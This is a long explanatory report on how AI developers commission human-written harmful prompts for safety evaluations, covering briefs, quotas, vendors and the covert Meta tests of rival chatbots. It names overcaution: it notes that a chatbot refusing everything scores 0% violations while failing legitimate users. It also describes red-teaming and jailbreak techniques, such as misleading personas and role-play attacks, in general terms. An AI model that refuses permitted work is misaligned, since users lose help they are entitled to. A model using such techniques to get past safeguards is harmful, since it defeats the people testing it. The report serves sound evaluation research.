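# Outsourced harmful-prompt writing for AI safety evaluations: labor, quality control and what the results can show

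## What harmful-prompt writing is and who does it

A prompt is the text that a user sends to an AI model such as ChatGPT. Harmful-prompt writing means writing requests that a safe model should refuse or handle with care, to test whether a model will produce dangerous, illegal or otherwise prohibited content. AI developers need thousands of these prompts, as do the makers of benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Many of these buyers get the prompts from outside companies, which pay employees or contractors to write them.

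Harmful-prompt writing is a form of red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as someone who wants to misuse it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to US military exercises in which some of the country's own forces played the enemy. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence "red". Computer security specialists later used the term for staged break-ins, and in AI it now covers anything from a specialist attacking a single model to a contractor writing harmful requests in a spreadsheet.

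### From the brief to the score

In a safety evaluation, a model responds to prompts. A judge compares each response with a written policy, and the score is the share of responses that break the policy.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot helps people commit petty crimes. The developer, as the client, writes a brief, the instructions on what prompts to produce and what to leave out. In it, the client requests 1,000 prompts in one hazard category (a type of harm on the client's list), here non-violent crime. The client also specifies a persona, the kind of user each prompt should imitate, here a naive one who asks outright. The client sends the brief to a vendor, a company that produces prompts for money, where a writer produces the prompt "How do I get into a cinema without a ticket and not get caught?" A reviewer at the vendor checks that the prompt fits the brief and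 does not repeat another, and the vendor delivers it with 999 others.

The client puts the cinema question to its chatbot, and a judge rates only the answer. The judge may be a person, another AI model or a mixture. It marks a violation if the chatbot lays out a plan for slipping past the staff, but not if the chatbot declines and mentions that weekday tickets are cheaper. For the AILuminate benchmark, *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of models with human ratings as a check, and the guidance for human raters is to evaluate "the responses, not the prompts".

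If 30 of the 1,000 responses break the policy, the violation rate is 3%:

violation rate = (violating responses ÷ all responses) × 100%

Studies of attacks on models call the same quantity the attack success rate. It depends on the prompts, the policy and the judge as well as on the model, so two rates are comparable only when those three stay fixed. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe a test in which Scale AI, a large vendor, put 1,849 human-written prompts about cyberattacks to six models. The worst model, whose weights anyone can download, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts, and the two best stayed under 1%. These rates are comparable because all six models faced the same prompts and the same judge, which marked a violation only when a response was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. A looser threshold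 would probably have raised every rate.

Wording also affects the violation rate. If the writer of the cinema question had opened with "I want to commit a crime", the chatbot would probably have refused more readily. A thousand prompts in that style could lower the rate to well below 3% without any change to the chatbot.

A chatbot can also reach a 0% violation rate by refusing everything. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) observed that a bot that answers every message with "I don't know how to respond" is inoffensive but nearly useless. For this reason, Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Evaluators who report a low violation rate also need to report how the model responds to harmless requests.

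### Other work that resembles it

News reports often use "data work" or "AI training" for several jobs that differ in what workers start with and what they produce.

| Work | Starting material | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-prompt writing | A brief | New requests that test a model's limits |
| Labelling | Existing text or images | A category for each item |
| Rating | A model's answers | A score, ranking or critique |
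| Moderation | Posts by a platform's users | A decision to keep or remove each post |

The best-known case of labelling is OpenAI's use of outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic, which Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Rating involves far more people. Reviewers have read real users' conversations with ChatGPT (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*), and OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). For content moderation, Facebook hired the outsourcing firm Samasource to screen violent and other sensitive content, and Samasource employed moderators in Kenya (AlgorithmWatch, *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*).

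Prompt writers have to invent harmful material, while moderators review what other people have made. Gillespie and colleagues describe red teamers who take on the persona of a harasser or a trafficker, devise a plan that such a person might follow, and then read the model's response. The hazard categories are much the same as in moderation, but inventing the material brings its own kind of distress.

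One person often does several of these jobs. Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, wrote provocations and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. A price or welfare rule for "prompt writing" may therefore also cover a good deal of reading and rating.

### Prompts for testing and prompts for training

A client can use the same prompt to evaluate a model or to train it to be safer. An evaluation measures how the model responds to the prompt, and the result is valid only if the model has not been trained on it. In safety training, the developer pairs the prompt with a good response, or with a better and a worse one, and adjusts the model until it handles such requests well. A model trained on the test prompts may do well on those and still fail when someone words the request differently. MLCommons, the non-profit behind AILuminate, keeps its official prompts confidential for this reason.

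Early projects collected material for both training and evaluation. Xu and colleagues gathered 5,784 conversations and assigned 5,080 to training, 513 to validation and 191 to a test set. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI developer Anthropic used attacks to compare a dozen models, and used some of the same attacks for training. Because they wanted training data from one model in particular, they gathered 17,739 attacks on it and between 1,151 and 3,081 on each of the others.

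Today the same vendors often sell both red teaming and training data. Scale AI, for example, offers red teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, and owns Outlier, a platform for AI training work. AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors, and nearly all of them wrote prompts or evaluated the answers to other people's. If a developer trains and tests a model on prompts from the same writers, a low violation rate may partly reflect the model's exposure to their phrasing in training. A buyer can ask the vendor about this overlap before signing, but a reader of the published result usually has no way to find out.

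### The supply chain

The client hires a vendor, which supplies the writers, sometimes through a subcontractor. One case has been reported in unusual detail. According to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* (2026), which relays a WIRED investigation, the client was Meta and the vendor was Covalen. Hundreds of Covalen's contractors posed as teenagers, sent prompts about suicide, drugs and sex to other companies' chatbots, and logged the replies in spreadsheets. One round, which ended in August 2025, included more than 45,000 prompts. Meta called the work standard industry practice and said that it does not train its own models on such comparisons. Clients mostly test their own models, but the division of labour is usually the same as in this case.

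SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, has published the widest public map of the suppliers. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, reports SOMO's finding that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. SOMO linked Amazon to 18 of these firms, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. The figures cover all kinds of data work, so they show where a client could buy harmful prompts but not who buys them. SOMO used only public sources and calls the map "likely incomplete".

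Silva divides the suppliers by business model. Outsourcing firms such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service to the client. Crowdwork platforms such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI offer tasks to a large online pool of people, who take them up by the project or by the piece. An outsourcing firm can more easily keep a stable team that learns the brief and has a supervisor at hand. A platform can reach more people in more places, though the client may know little about them.

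Twenty of the 30 companies have their headquarters in the United States, but much of the labour takes place in poorer countries. AlgorithmWatch found that Outlier gives its clients and projects code names such as Cabbage Patch, so most workers do not know whose model they are working on. Clients also seldom name their suppliers. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta declined to disclose which human annotation services they had used.

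In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, and Google soon cut ties with the vendor, reportedly to keep Google's strategy and data from Meta. An order for harmful prompts is sensitive in the same way, because it lists the failures a developer is worried about.

### From crowdworkers to vendors

People were paid to attack safety classifiers, programs that sort text into safe and offensive, before they were paid to attack chatbots. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would label safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on the successful messages and had workers try to beat the new version. The workers' average score for beating it, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 4.56 in the first round to 1.6 in the third.

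Xu and colleagues, at Facebook, applied the method to chatbots themselves. Their crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations and tried to provoke the bot into an unsafe reply, often by being offensive first. In more than 42% of the conversations, the worker sent at least three unsafe messages or probing questions. Google followed with its LaMDA chatbot, limiting each conversation to five to ten exchanges and asking workers to be "as creatively provocative as possible" on every turn (*LaMDA*, 2022).

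Later in 2022 Anthropic released the largest collection of the period, 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 307 of them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 on Upwork, a freelance site. The researchers gave the workers a short list of example topics and let them decide what counted as "harmful." About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, so the dataset is much narrower than one would expect from 324 contributors.

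In all of these projects, the researchers set the task and published an account of it. Since then, Gillespie and colleagues write, companies have increasingly shifted red teaming from their own employees to outside data-work vendors, often overseas. Volunteers and invited experts still take part. In 2023, for example, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference. Commissioned work has become more formal. Scale sorted the prompts in its September 2026 cyber test by eight attacker capabilities and 20 tactics, and Oathout and colleagues advise clients to settle the taxonomy and scoring rules before testing starts. Their employer sells this service, so their post is better evidence of what vendors offer than of how well the service works.

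### What the public can see

Open datasets give only a partial view of this market. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open safety datasets released between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 112 (77.8%) served only for evaluation. People wrote 70 of the datasets (48.6%) by hand, but those people were mostly the researchers who published them. Crowdworkers and competition entrants wrote a much smaller share. Another 26 datasets came from templates, in which a program fills the gaps in a stock sentence. Language models generated all of the entries in 21 (20.6%) of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older ones.

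Few of these resemble the several thousand prompts that a vendor might write to a client's brief. Most commissioned sets stay unpublished, partly because public prompts soon end up in training data. Röttger and colleagues also looked at 29 releases of leading models. Developers reported safety results for 16 of them, and for 11 of those they relied on undisclosed proprietary data. Much of what researchers know about the quality of harmful prompts therefore comes from sets they wrote themselves, and commissioned prompts may be better or worse.

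Buyers of harmful prompts, and readers of the violation rates measured with them, face four questions. Are the prompts varied, or did a few prolific writers produce most of them? Are they realistic, given that the writers are only pretending to want what they ask for? Did anyone protect the writers while they worked? And would the same model look safer, or more dangerous, if a different vendor had supplied the prompts?

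## Writing the brief: what to ask for and what to forbid

The brief determines much of what a safety score can mean. In it, the client chooses the harms to test, the kinds of user to imitate, the languages, the number of prompts of each kind and the material writers must leave out. If the client omits the requests a model handles badly, the model will look safe no matter how skilled the writers are.

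Most briefs stay private. The best public record is for version 1.0 of AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark. Three suppliers produced English prompts for it in 12 hazard categories. Ghosh and colleagues describe two sets of 12,000 prompts, a practice set for developers to find problems and an official set that MLCommons uses for grading. Both sets were drawn at random from the same pool.

### Hazard categories

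The 12 categories fall into three groups. The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive). The nonphysical hazards are intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy. The contextual hazards are sexual content and specialized advice on elections, finance, health and law. Some products offer such content on purpose, so their testers can leave out these two categories.

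Writers need each category's definition as well as its name. In most of the crime categories, a response may describe a crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. Smoking does not count as self-harm because smokers do not intend to harm themselves. Defamation covers damaging falsehoods about living people but not about anyone who died at least 25 years ago, so every model will pass a defamation prompt that asks for a scandalous lie about Napoleon.

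These definitions cover responses, so the vendor has to work out which requests might lead to a bad response. *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*, by Toloka, one of the three suppliers, describes 375 subcategories. Manslaughter, for example, is a subcategory of murder, which falls under violent crimes. Toloka delivered 12,000 English prompts, an average of 32 per subcategory.

The definitions also limit what a good score can show. AILuminate v1.0, for example, does not test for bias or for the accuracy of medical advice. Raters check whether health advice carries a disclaimer but not whether the advice is correct, so a chatbot could recommend the wrong dose of a medicine, add "consult your doctor" and pass.

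### Personas

AILuminate's writers imitated two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user, a naive persona and a knowledgeable one. The knowledgeable persona has a basic understanding of AI safety and gives a misleading context, for instance by claiming to be a safety researcher. Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert who studies each refusal and adapts the next attempt, which neither persona does, would get a substantially higher violation rate.

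MLCommons has since built a separate test for jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them, averaged over all systems and categories. A client who needs to know how a system responds to determined attackers has to order a jailbreak test as well, because more prompts from naive personas will not show this.

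Personas can also change during a project. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) summarises an earlier version of the benchmark, which had typical, malicious and vulnerable users. Toloka's account of v1.0 lists three personas, including an everyday user with safe intentions who might ask which household substances to keep apart. That user fits neither of the two published personas. A buyer who wants a separate violation rate for each persona should say in the brief how to classify such cases, with an example of each.

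### Languages and turns

MLCommons planned prompts in English, French, Simplified Chinese and Hindi. It let suppliers write in English and translate, or start in another language, and it accepted machine translation if people revised the result. MLCommons (2025) released the French version in February 2025. Chinese coverage is still limited, and Hindi is in development.

If the translation is good, a model that refuses a request in English and complies in French has a weakness in French. But translated prompts carry over the assumptions of the place where they were written. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* lists this as a known problem with the Hindi prompts, for which the main suppliers relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking India. MLCommons therefore also commissioned the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech, which worked with social workers, journalists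 and psychologists to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes.

For its newer work in Asia, MLCommons has local partners write the prompts and decide what a good answer is. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) gives the example of a user who wonders whether to buy a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement present. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase for seeing someone off at a funeral, so a good answer includes a warning. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark with similar material, includes a case about a picnic on the protected royal tombs of Gyeongju, South Korea, where a good answer depends on local law. Translating American prompts would not produce either case. But prompts written in different countries may differ in difficulty, so a higher violation rate in Korea than in India could come from the prompts. A client who needs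 both comparable and locally specific results can order a translated core and a local supplement, and report them separately.

The client must also choose between single messages and conversations. AILuminate uses single messages, so every model receives identical text, but it cannot detect harm that builds up over a long exchange. In a conversation, the writer's next message depends on the model's last reply, so no two models face the same test and the writer's skill affects the result. A brief for conversations also has to specify whether to score each conversation or each reply. If one reply in a 15-turn conversation is unsafe, the violation rate is 100% per conversation but about 7% per reply.

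### Quotas

Each AILuminate supplier provided roughly a third of the prompts, spread evenly over categories and personas. The 24,000 prompts therefore fill a grid of 12 × 2 × 3 = 72 cells:

24,000 ÷ (12 categories × 2 personas × 3 suppliers) ≈ 333 prompts per cell

Half of the prompts in each cell, about 167, are in the official set. The margins below show how precisely that set can measure a true violation rate of 3%.

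| Part of the official set | Prompts | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12,000 | ±0.3 |
| One category | 1,000 | ±1.1 |
| One category and persona | 500 | ±1.5 |
| One category, persona and supplier | about 167 | ±2.6 |

The margins of error come from the standard formula for a percentage, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the violation rate and n is the number of prompts. The formula treats every prompt as independent, so the margins are too narrow when one writer has produced hundreds of them. It also ignores mistakes by the judge.

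With an even grid, the client can measure a rare harm as precisely as a common one. Suppose requests about indiscriminate weapons make up 0.1% of real misuse. A sample of 12,000 prompts in proportion to real misuse would contain 12 such requests, and a model that failed one in 20 of them would more likely than not answer all 12 without a violation. The even grid has 1,000. The client can also compare the three suppliers, because they all covered the same subjects. If one had written mostly about weapons and another mostly about copyright, nobody could tell whether a difference in violation rates came from the supplier or the subject.

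The drawback of an even grid, with the same number of prompts in each category, is that its overall violation rate reflects a mix of requests that no product receives. Suppose a model has a violation rate of 13% on specialized advice and 1% in each of the other 11 categories. Its overall rate on the even grid is (13 + 11 × 1) ÷ 12 = 2%. If half of the harmful requests to the real product concern specialized advice, the rate in use is 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 1 = 7%.

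Real use does look uneven. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared several collections of red-team conversations with real ones that users flagged because the chatbot behaved badly. About 30% of the flagged conversations were about advice and recommendations, and only 0.4% fell in a group of requests for help with malicious acts. In the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected at Anthropic, that group made up 21%. The flagged conversations are the closest thing in the comparison to a real distribution, but they are a poor guide to misuse because users who want help with a crime are unlikely to complain when they get it.

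A client that knows what its own users ask about can correct for this afterwards by multiplying the rate in each category by that category's share of real requests and adding the results. The even grid makes this correction possible because it puts enough prompts in every category. Severity matters as well as frequency, since one useful answer about a biological weapon could matter more than thousands of careless tips about tax, so the separate category rates deserve more attention than the total.

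The split between personas affects the total in the same way. MLCommons' *AI Safety Prompt Generation Expression of Interest* (2024), a call for suppliers, asked for about 80% simple malicious or vulnerable prompts and 20% "generic adversarial" ones. The published benchmark has an even split. A model with a violation rate of 1% on simple prompts and 6% on adversarial ones would have an overall rate of 2% with the original mix and 3.5% with an even one.

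### Novelty, metadata and ownership

A novelty rule stops suppliers from delivering prompts that are already in models' training data. MLCommons required novel prompts, but let suppliers make variants of a new "seed" prompt as long as the variants were not essentially the same. Suppliers that worked from seeds had to hand over and explain their templates.

Under these rules, software could do much of the writing. For a set of 12,000 prompts, Toloka had experts write 200 "golden" prompts as examples for people and for a language model. The model generated prompts, which experts then accepted, improved or rejected. Toloka says it finished in six weeks. This process doesn't break the novelty rule, but prompts based on 200 examples may be less varied than a client would expect from a set that large. A client who wants human writing has to specify that in the brief, along with whether writers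 may use a model to polish or translate their drafts.

MLCommons required suppliers to record each prompt's persona, original language, and source of text or translation, and whether a language model had generated or translated any part. It encouraged but did not require further labels, such as grammatical person, ambiguity and rhetorical style. Ghosh and colleagues do not mention a code for the individual writer. Adding an anonymous code at the start takes very little effort and lets the client check later whether a few people wrote most of the set. Vendors may be unable to reconstruct that information after delivery.

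MLCommons owns all the prompts and metadata and may publish them. So far it has published a tenth of the practice set, and it gives developers the rest on request. It also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the secret official set. If a model does well on the old official prompts but clearly worse on new ones of the same kind, its developer has probably trained on the old ones or on something close to them.

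Secrecy is harder to keep on the vendor's side. Each supplier knows the prompts it delivered, and Toloka's account ends with an offer to build customised datasets for other clients. If the ownership clause covers only the delivered prompts, the vendor could reuse the golden examples, scenarios and templates used to write them. A developer could then train on prompts closely resembling those in the test without seeing the test itself. The contract should also cover those working materials and rejected drafts.

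### Looser and tighter instructions

AILuminate's suppliers had a quota for every category and persona. Other clients have left far more to the writers. Ganguli and colleagues, for example, essentially asked theirs to "make the AI behave badly". Such an open brief can uncover harms the client did not think of, but it also lets writers favour whatever is familiar or easy, particularly if they earn more for successful attacks.

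Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the opposite approach with STAR (SocioTechnical Approach to Red Teaming). Before each conversation, software fills in a template with up to five instructions. The template gives the writer a rule from the safety policy to make the model break, a level of adversariality (low, medium or high) and a use case, such as searching for information or entertainment. The writer can choose any topic but has to commit to it. If the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes, the software also picks a demographic group as the target. One writer might have to coax the model into stereotyping a particular group during an ordinary search for information, while another might have to openly attack the rule on medical advice.

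In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations this way, averaging 16 turns each. To check coverage, Weidinger and colleagues plotted a sample of them on a map that places conversations with similar meanings close together, alongside the Anthropic attacks and conversations from the DEF CON event. They judged by eye that STAR's conversations were well spread and less clustered than the others. But when they divided the map into 20 clusters, the three largest held 56% of the STAR conversations, a larger share than for Anthropic (52%) or DEF CON (43%).

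STAR's largest clusters were gender stereotypes, racism and medicine, the topics its instructions had directed writers to. The method therefore seems better at steering writers than at producing a broad collection. That is still useful to a client that knows what it wants to test. Every conversation comes with its parameters, so the client can look up which combinations caused failures without paying for more labelling. Each parameter also gives the writer one more thing to keep in mind, which limits how many a brief can include.

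The wording of the instructions can change the violation rate even when the target stays the same. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and found instructions that ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions for human testers, including Anthropic's, for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI model wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 resulting versions, and the researchers ran these against five other models, for 22,500 attacks in total. They used the same attacking model, method for refining attacks and judge throughout.

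The vaguest and the most specific descriptions of a harm led to more successful attacks than those in between. Short and long instructions also led to more successful attacks than medium-length ones. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm.

These results are not a good reason to drop the definitions from a brief, because a high violation rate means little if writers and judges disagree about what counts as harm. The evidence on length, examples and definitions is also thin, since it comes from only five original texts that differ in many other ways. The attackers were models, with software to refine their prompts, so the effect on human writers could be larger or smaller. A safer conclusion is that if a client rewrites the brief between two model releases, or two vendors work from different versions, part of any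 difference in violation rates may come from the wording. Feffer and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their instructions for this reason.

### What writers may not write

For most hazard categories, a client can rely on general rules, such as a ban on naming real private individuals. Sexual content about children and technical detail about weapons need their own rules, because a successful test can create something that is illegal or dangerous to possess.

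Under AILuminate's definitions, a response can describe a murder without breaking the policy, but any response that describes the sexual abuse of a child is a violation. When a prompt written to elicit such a violation works, the writer sees the description and the client has a copy on file. If the model generates images, the output may legally be child sexual abuse material.

Thorn, a US non-profit that builds technology to protect children, collected developers' accounts of how they handle this. Portnoff and Simpson (2025) published them in *Safety by Design* without independent checks. Meta told Thorn that US federal law forbids creating or attempting to create such material even to test a safety system, and that this limits its red teaming. Google reported testing "to the extent legally permissible", using more than 19,000 adversarial prompts on child safety and evaluating over 700,000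 model responses in 2024. Some of its text prompts concerned grooming, which a tester can examine without producing an image. Anthropic said its own child safety experts lead the work, after training in how to report and preserve illegal material, and that it also commissions tests from outside specialists. Mistral AI, a French developer, runs automated tests with data from its own staff and external providers.

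None of these accounts suggests that a general pool of freelancers should write such prompts. US federal law on child sexual abuse material covers images and video, so a written prompt usually falls outside it, although obscenity law can still apply to text. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorised developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can produce such material. A client in the UK needs to check which rules are in force and confirm that its own authorisation would protect a vendor's writers.

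The law on weapons information depends more on purpose. US federal law forbids teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the knowledge to be used for a violent crime, which a tester does not. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 is broader and makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. A tester who stores a model's detailed answer may have to show that they have such an excuse.

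Safety matters here as much as law. Technical detail makes a knowledgeable persona more convincing, so a keen writer may look for it. The prompt file would then contain hazardous information before any model had answered. A client can prevent this by having writers request the information without supplying any, and by forbidding research into methods. If the test needs real expertise, the client can give that part to a small group of specialists on a secure system. For both subjects, the brief should also say when a writer must stop, whom to tell and who may open the responses.

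### The Cannes project

Meta's tests of rival chatbots, known internally as Cannes, show that a brief can raise problems beyond the content of the prompts. *« Benchmarks de sécurité de l'IA »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) gives 29 June 2026 as the publication date of WIRED's investigation. The contractors set up dummy accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, with birth dates that made the users appear to be under 18. One spreadsheet listed the false names, throwaway email addresses and passwords. The Next Web reports that the work was still under way in April 2026.

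WIRED examined 3,748 of the prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more were about eating disorders, and at least 239 involved sex or romance. Many were written in the voice of a child in crisis, such as a pregnant 13-year-old who wants to know where to buy pills. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED thought the prompts did not amount to illegal obscenity or to soliciting child sexual abuse material. Some contractors had feared that the prompts did, which suggests that nobody had convincingly explained the law to them.

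Meta defended the project as "a responsible, industry-standard practice" that helps make chatbots age-appropriate. The dummy accounts make sense because a chatbot may apply some protections only when the account belongs to a minor, and a tester who merely types "I am 13" from an adult's account will not see them. Comparisons with rivals are also common. Contractors on Google's Bard, for example, compared its answers with ChatGPT's.

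But the companies whose chatbots Meta tested had not agreed to the testing. According to The Next Web, all three prohibit this kind of testing in their terms of service. Character.AI said the project had violated its terms, and OpenAI said it was looking into the matter. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* notes that Google could not tell from the available information whether the tests broke its rules. Google added that Gemini had responded in line with its policies in the company's own checks.

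Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed some of the prompts and rejected the claim that this was standard practice. Chowdhury objected to a long-running project with accounts "masquerading as children", and described a grey zone where safety can become "a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices". Meta denies training on the answers, but the documents WIRED saw do not show what it did with them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cannes was mainly safety research or a study of the competition.

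Meta's response to the failures it found would be better evidence than its description of the project. If a rival's chatbot gave a supposed 13-year-old dangerous advice, a client concerned with child safety had reason to warn the company that ran it. The three companies did not know the tests were taking place. A brief for such work can require permission from the owner of each system. If the client decides to go ahead without permission, the brief can instead require a lawyer's written approval, a limit on how the client may use the answers and a deadline for reporting serious failures to the owner.

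## Choosing and paying the writers

Two vendors can follow the same brief and deliver very different prompts, because their writers know different things and are paid differently. A client can find writers through six sources, and many projects combine several.

| Source | What it does well | What it tends to miss | How this shows in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Many attacks in a short time | Specialist knowledge | Stock sentences with one word changed, and a few people who write most of the set |
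| Staff of outsourcing firms | Steady output to a detailed brief | Places and groups the staff don't know | Full quotas, but formal or translated wording |
| Subject experts | Requests that take training to write or judge | Volume, and anything outside their field | Small sets with deep coverage of one subject |
| Community groups | Local insults, customs and situations | Harms the group rarely deals with | Rich detail on some targets and little on others |
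| Open competitions | Attacks nobody thought to request | Control over topics | Duplicates and lopsided categories |
| Language models with human review | Scale and even coverage | Everyday speech, and topics the model refuses | Many variants of a few ideas |

The row on outsourcing firms has the least evidence behind it because vendors rarely publish what their staff write. Published datasets show the strengths and gaps of the other sources in more detail.

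### Crowds, experts and competitions

Ganguli and colleagues list several things that their 324 crowdworkers missed. Anthropic had trained the models partly on computer code, yet the researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious code. Some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, but the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell a usable answer from nonsense. Anthropic's staff also found that attacks in which the model plays a malevolent character could succeed, but the crowdworkers' dataset has no attacks of this type.

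The workers' backgrounds may explain other gaps. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 82% were white, two-thirds had a degree and none was under 25. A client who wants prompts in the voice of an American teenager would have to recruit other writers.

Ganguli and colleagues suggest hiring specialist organisations for subjects that need training. MLCommons did this for suicide and self-harm, though more for rating than for writing. Psychiatric experts at Brainstorm, a mental health lab at Stanford University, marked unacceptable responses that an ordinary rater might miss. They also graded how strongly each prompt suggested suicidal thinking, so that raters could take the user's apparent state into account when judging a response. The same experts would be little help with prompts about copyright, so a client with 12 hazard categories may need several such groups.

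Competitions reach people no vendor would have thought to hire. In Adversarial Nibbler, an open international challenge, participants looked for innocent-sounding prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. One example is "Friday prayers", which produced only pictures of Muslims, although other faiths also hold services on Fridays. But participants choose what to work on, which can leave the data repetitive and unbalanced. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) reused the data in *From Seed to Harvest* and found only 3,748 different prompts among 6,105, with about eight times as many in the sexual category as in the hate category. To balance the set, they kept 250 prompts from each of four categories and left out nearly three-quarters of the unique ones.

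### How MLCommons chose its suppliers

The three core suppliers for AILuminate came out of a formal selection, which Ghosh and colleagues describe:

1. MLCommons gathered more than 25 candidates through direct contacts and a public call.
2. It invited six of them to submit a full proposal and attend an interview.
3. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals on five criteria: organisational strength and communication, strength of the proposal, previous work and expertise, method, and cost. A weighted average combined the scores. Another member, who gave no scores, managed the process.
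4. MLCommons held second interviews and considered them together with the scores.
5. It chose three core suppliers and invited several other organisations to run pilot projects.

Separating the manager from the scorers makes it harder for one person to steer the contract to a favoured supplier. But MLCommons has not published the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much a low price helped a bid. None of the five criteria explicitly covers who will write the prompts, what the writers will earn or how the supplier will protect them.

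A client who copies this procedure can add a paid trial before the final choice. Each finalist writes 100 prompts to the same brief, including some in a category where local or technical knowledge matters. The client then learns what a proposal can easily hide, such as whether the Hindi prompts were translated from English.

### Hindi prompts from two kinds of supplier

A community group can bring in writers with ties to the people whom abuse targets, as Tattle Civic Tech did in one of the pilot projects, which produced Hindi prompts on hate and sex-related crimes. Many of the social workers, journalists and other contributors belonged to targeted communities or worked with them. Tattle Civic Tech's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) lists 24 experts, who met in six online workshops in September and October 2024. They worked in groups of six to eight, discussing cases and writing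 prompts in a shared document.

The experts wrote fewer than half of the delivered prompts themselves.

| Origin of the prompt | Hate | Sex-related crimes |
|---|---|---|
| An expert wrote all of it | 359 | 493 |
| Tattle's team wrote it (for hate, from stereotypes the experts described) | 223 | 96 |
| The team filled in a template | 419 | 274 |
| The team varied the symbols or punctuation | 0 | 50 |
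| A language model wrote the prompt or its template | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,001 | 1,013 |

The experts wrote 852 of the 2,014 prompts (42%) in full. Much of the rest draws on what they said in the workshops, but a buyer who is told that social workers and journalists "wrote" a dataset should ask for a table like this one.

The experts also found a problem with MLCommons' standard, which generally allows a model to give facts about a crime. In India, it is illegal to identify the victim of a sex-related crime or to reveal the sex of a child before birth, and many people have searched online for victims' names. The experts therefore added prompts that asked for such facts, which a translator working from English examples would have had no reason to do.

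Ghosh and colleagues write that a separate report compares these prompts with the Hindi prompts from the core suppliers, and they cite Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025), *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs*. That paper surveys how well 28 models handle Indian languages, and it excludes safety datasets by design. MLCommons describes the comparison as "forthcoming" on its website. The citation therefore seems to be a mistake, and the full comparison may never have appeared.

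Tattle published an informal review of a sample from one other vendor, which it does not name. The hate prompts were clearly translated from American English. Several were about prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hate in India, and the Hindi was too formal. The prompts on sex-related crimes were more relevant but left out many of the practices, settings and relationships involved in such crimes in India.

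Tattle was judging a competitor's work and did not report the sample size or any counts. Still, its reading fits the weakness that MLCommons acknowledges in the core suppliers' Hindi prompts. The two sets also have very different targets. In Tattle's hate set, 228 prompts target a religion and 131 a caste. A model that refused every insult about Black Americans in Hindi but still produced abuse about a caste would score well on the translated prompts. Nobody has published violation rates for the two sets, so the size of that effect is unknown.

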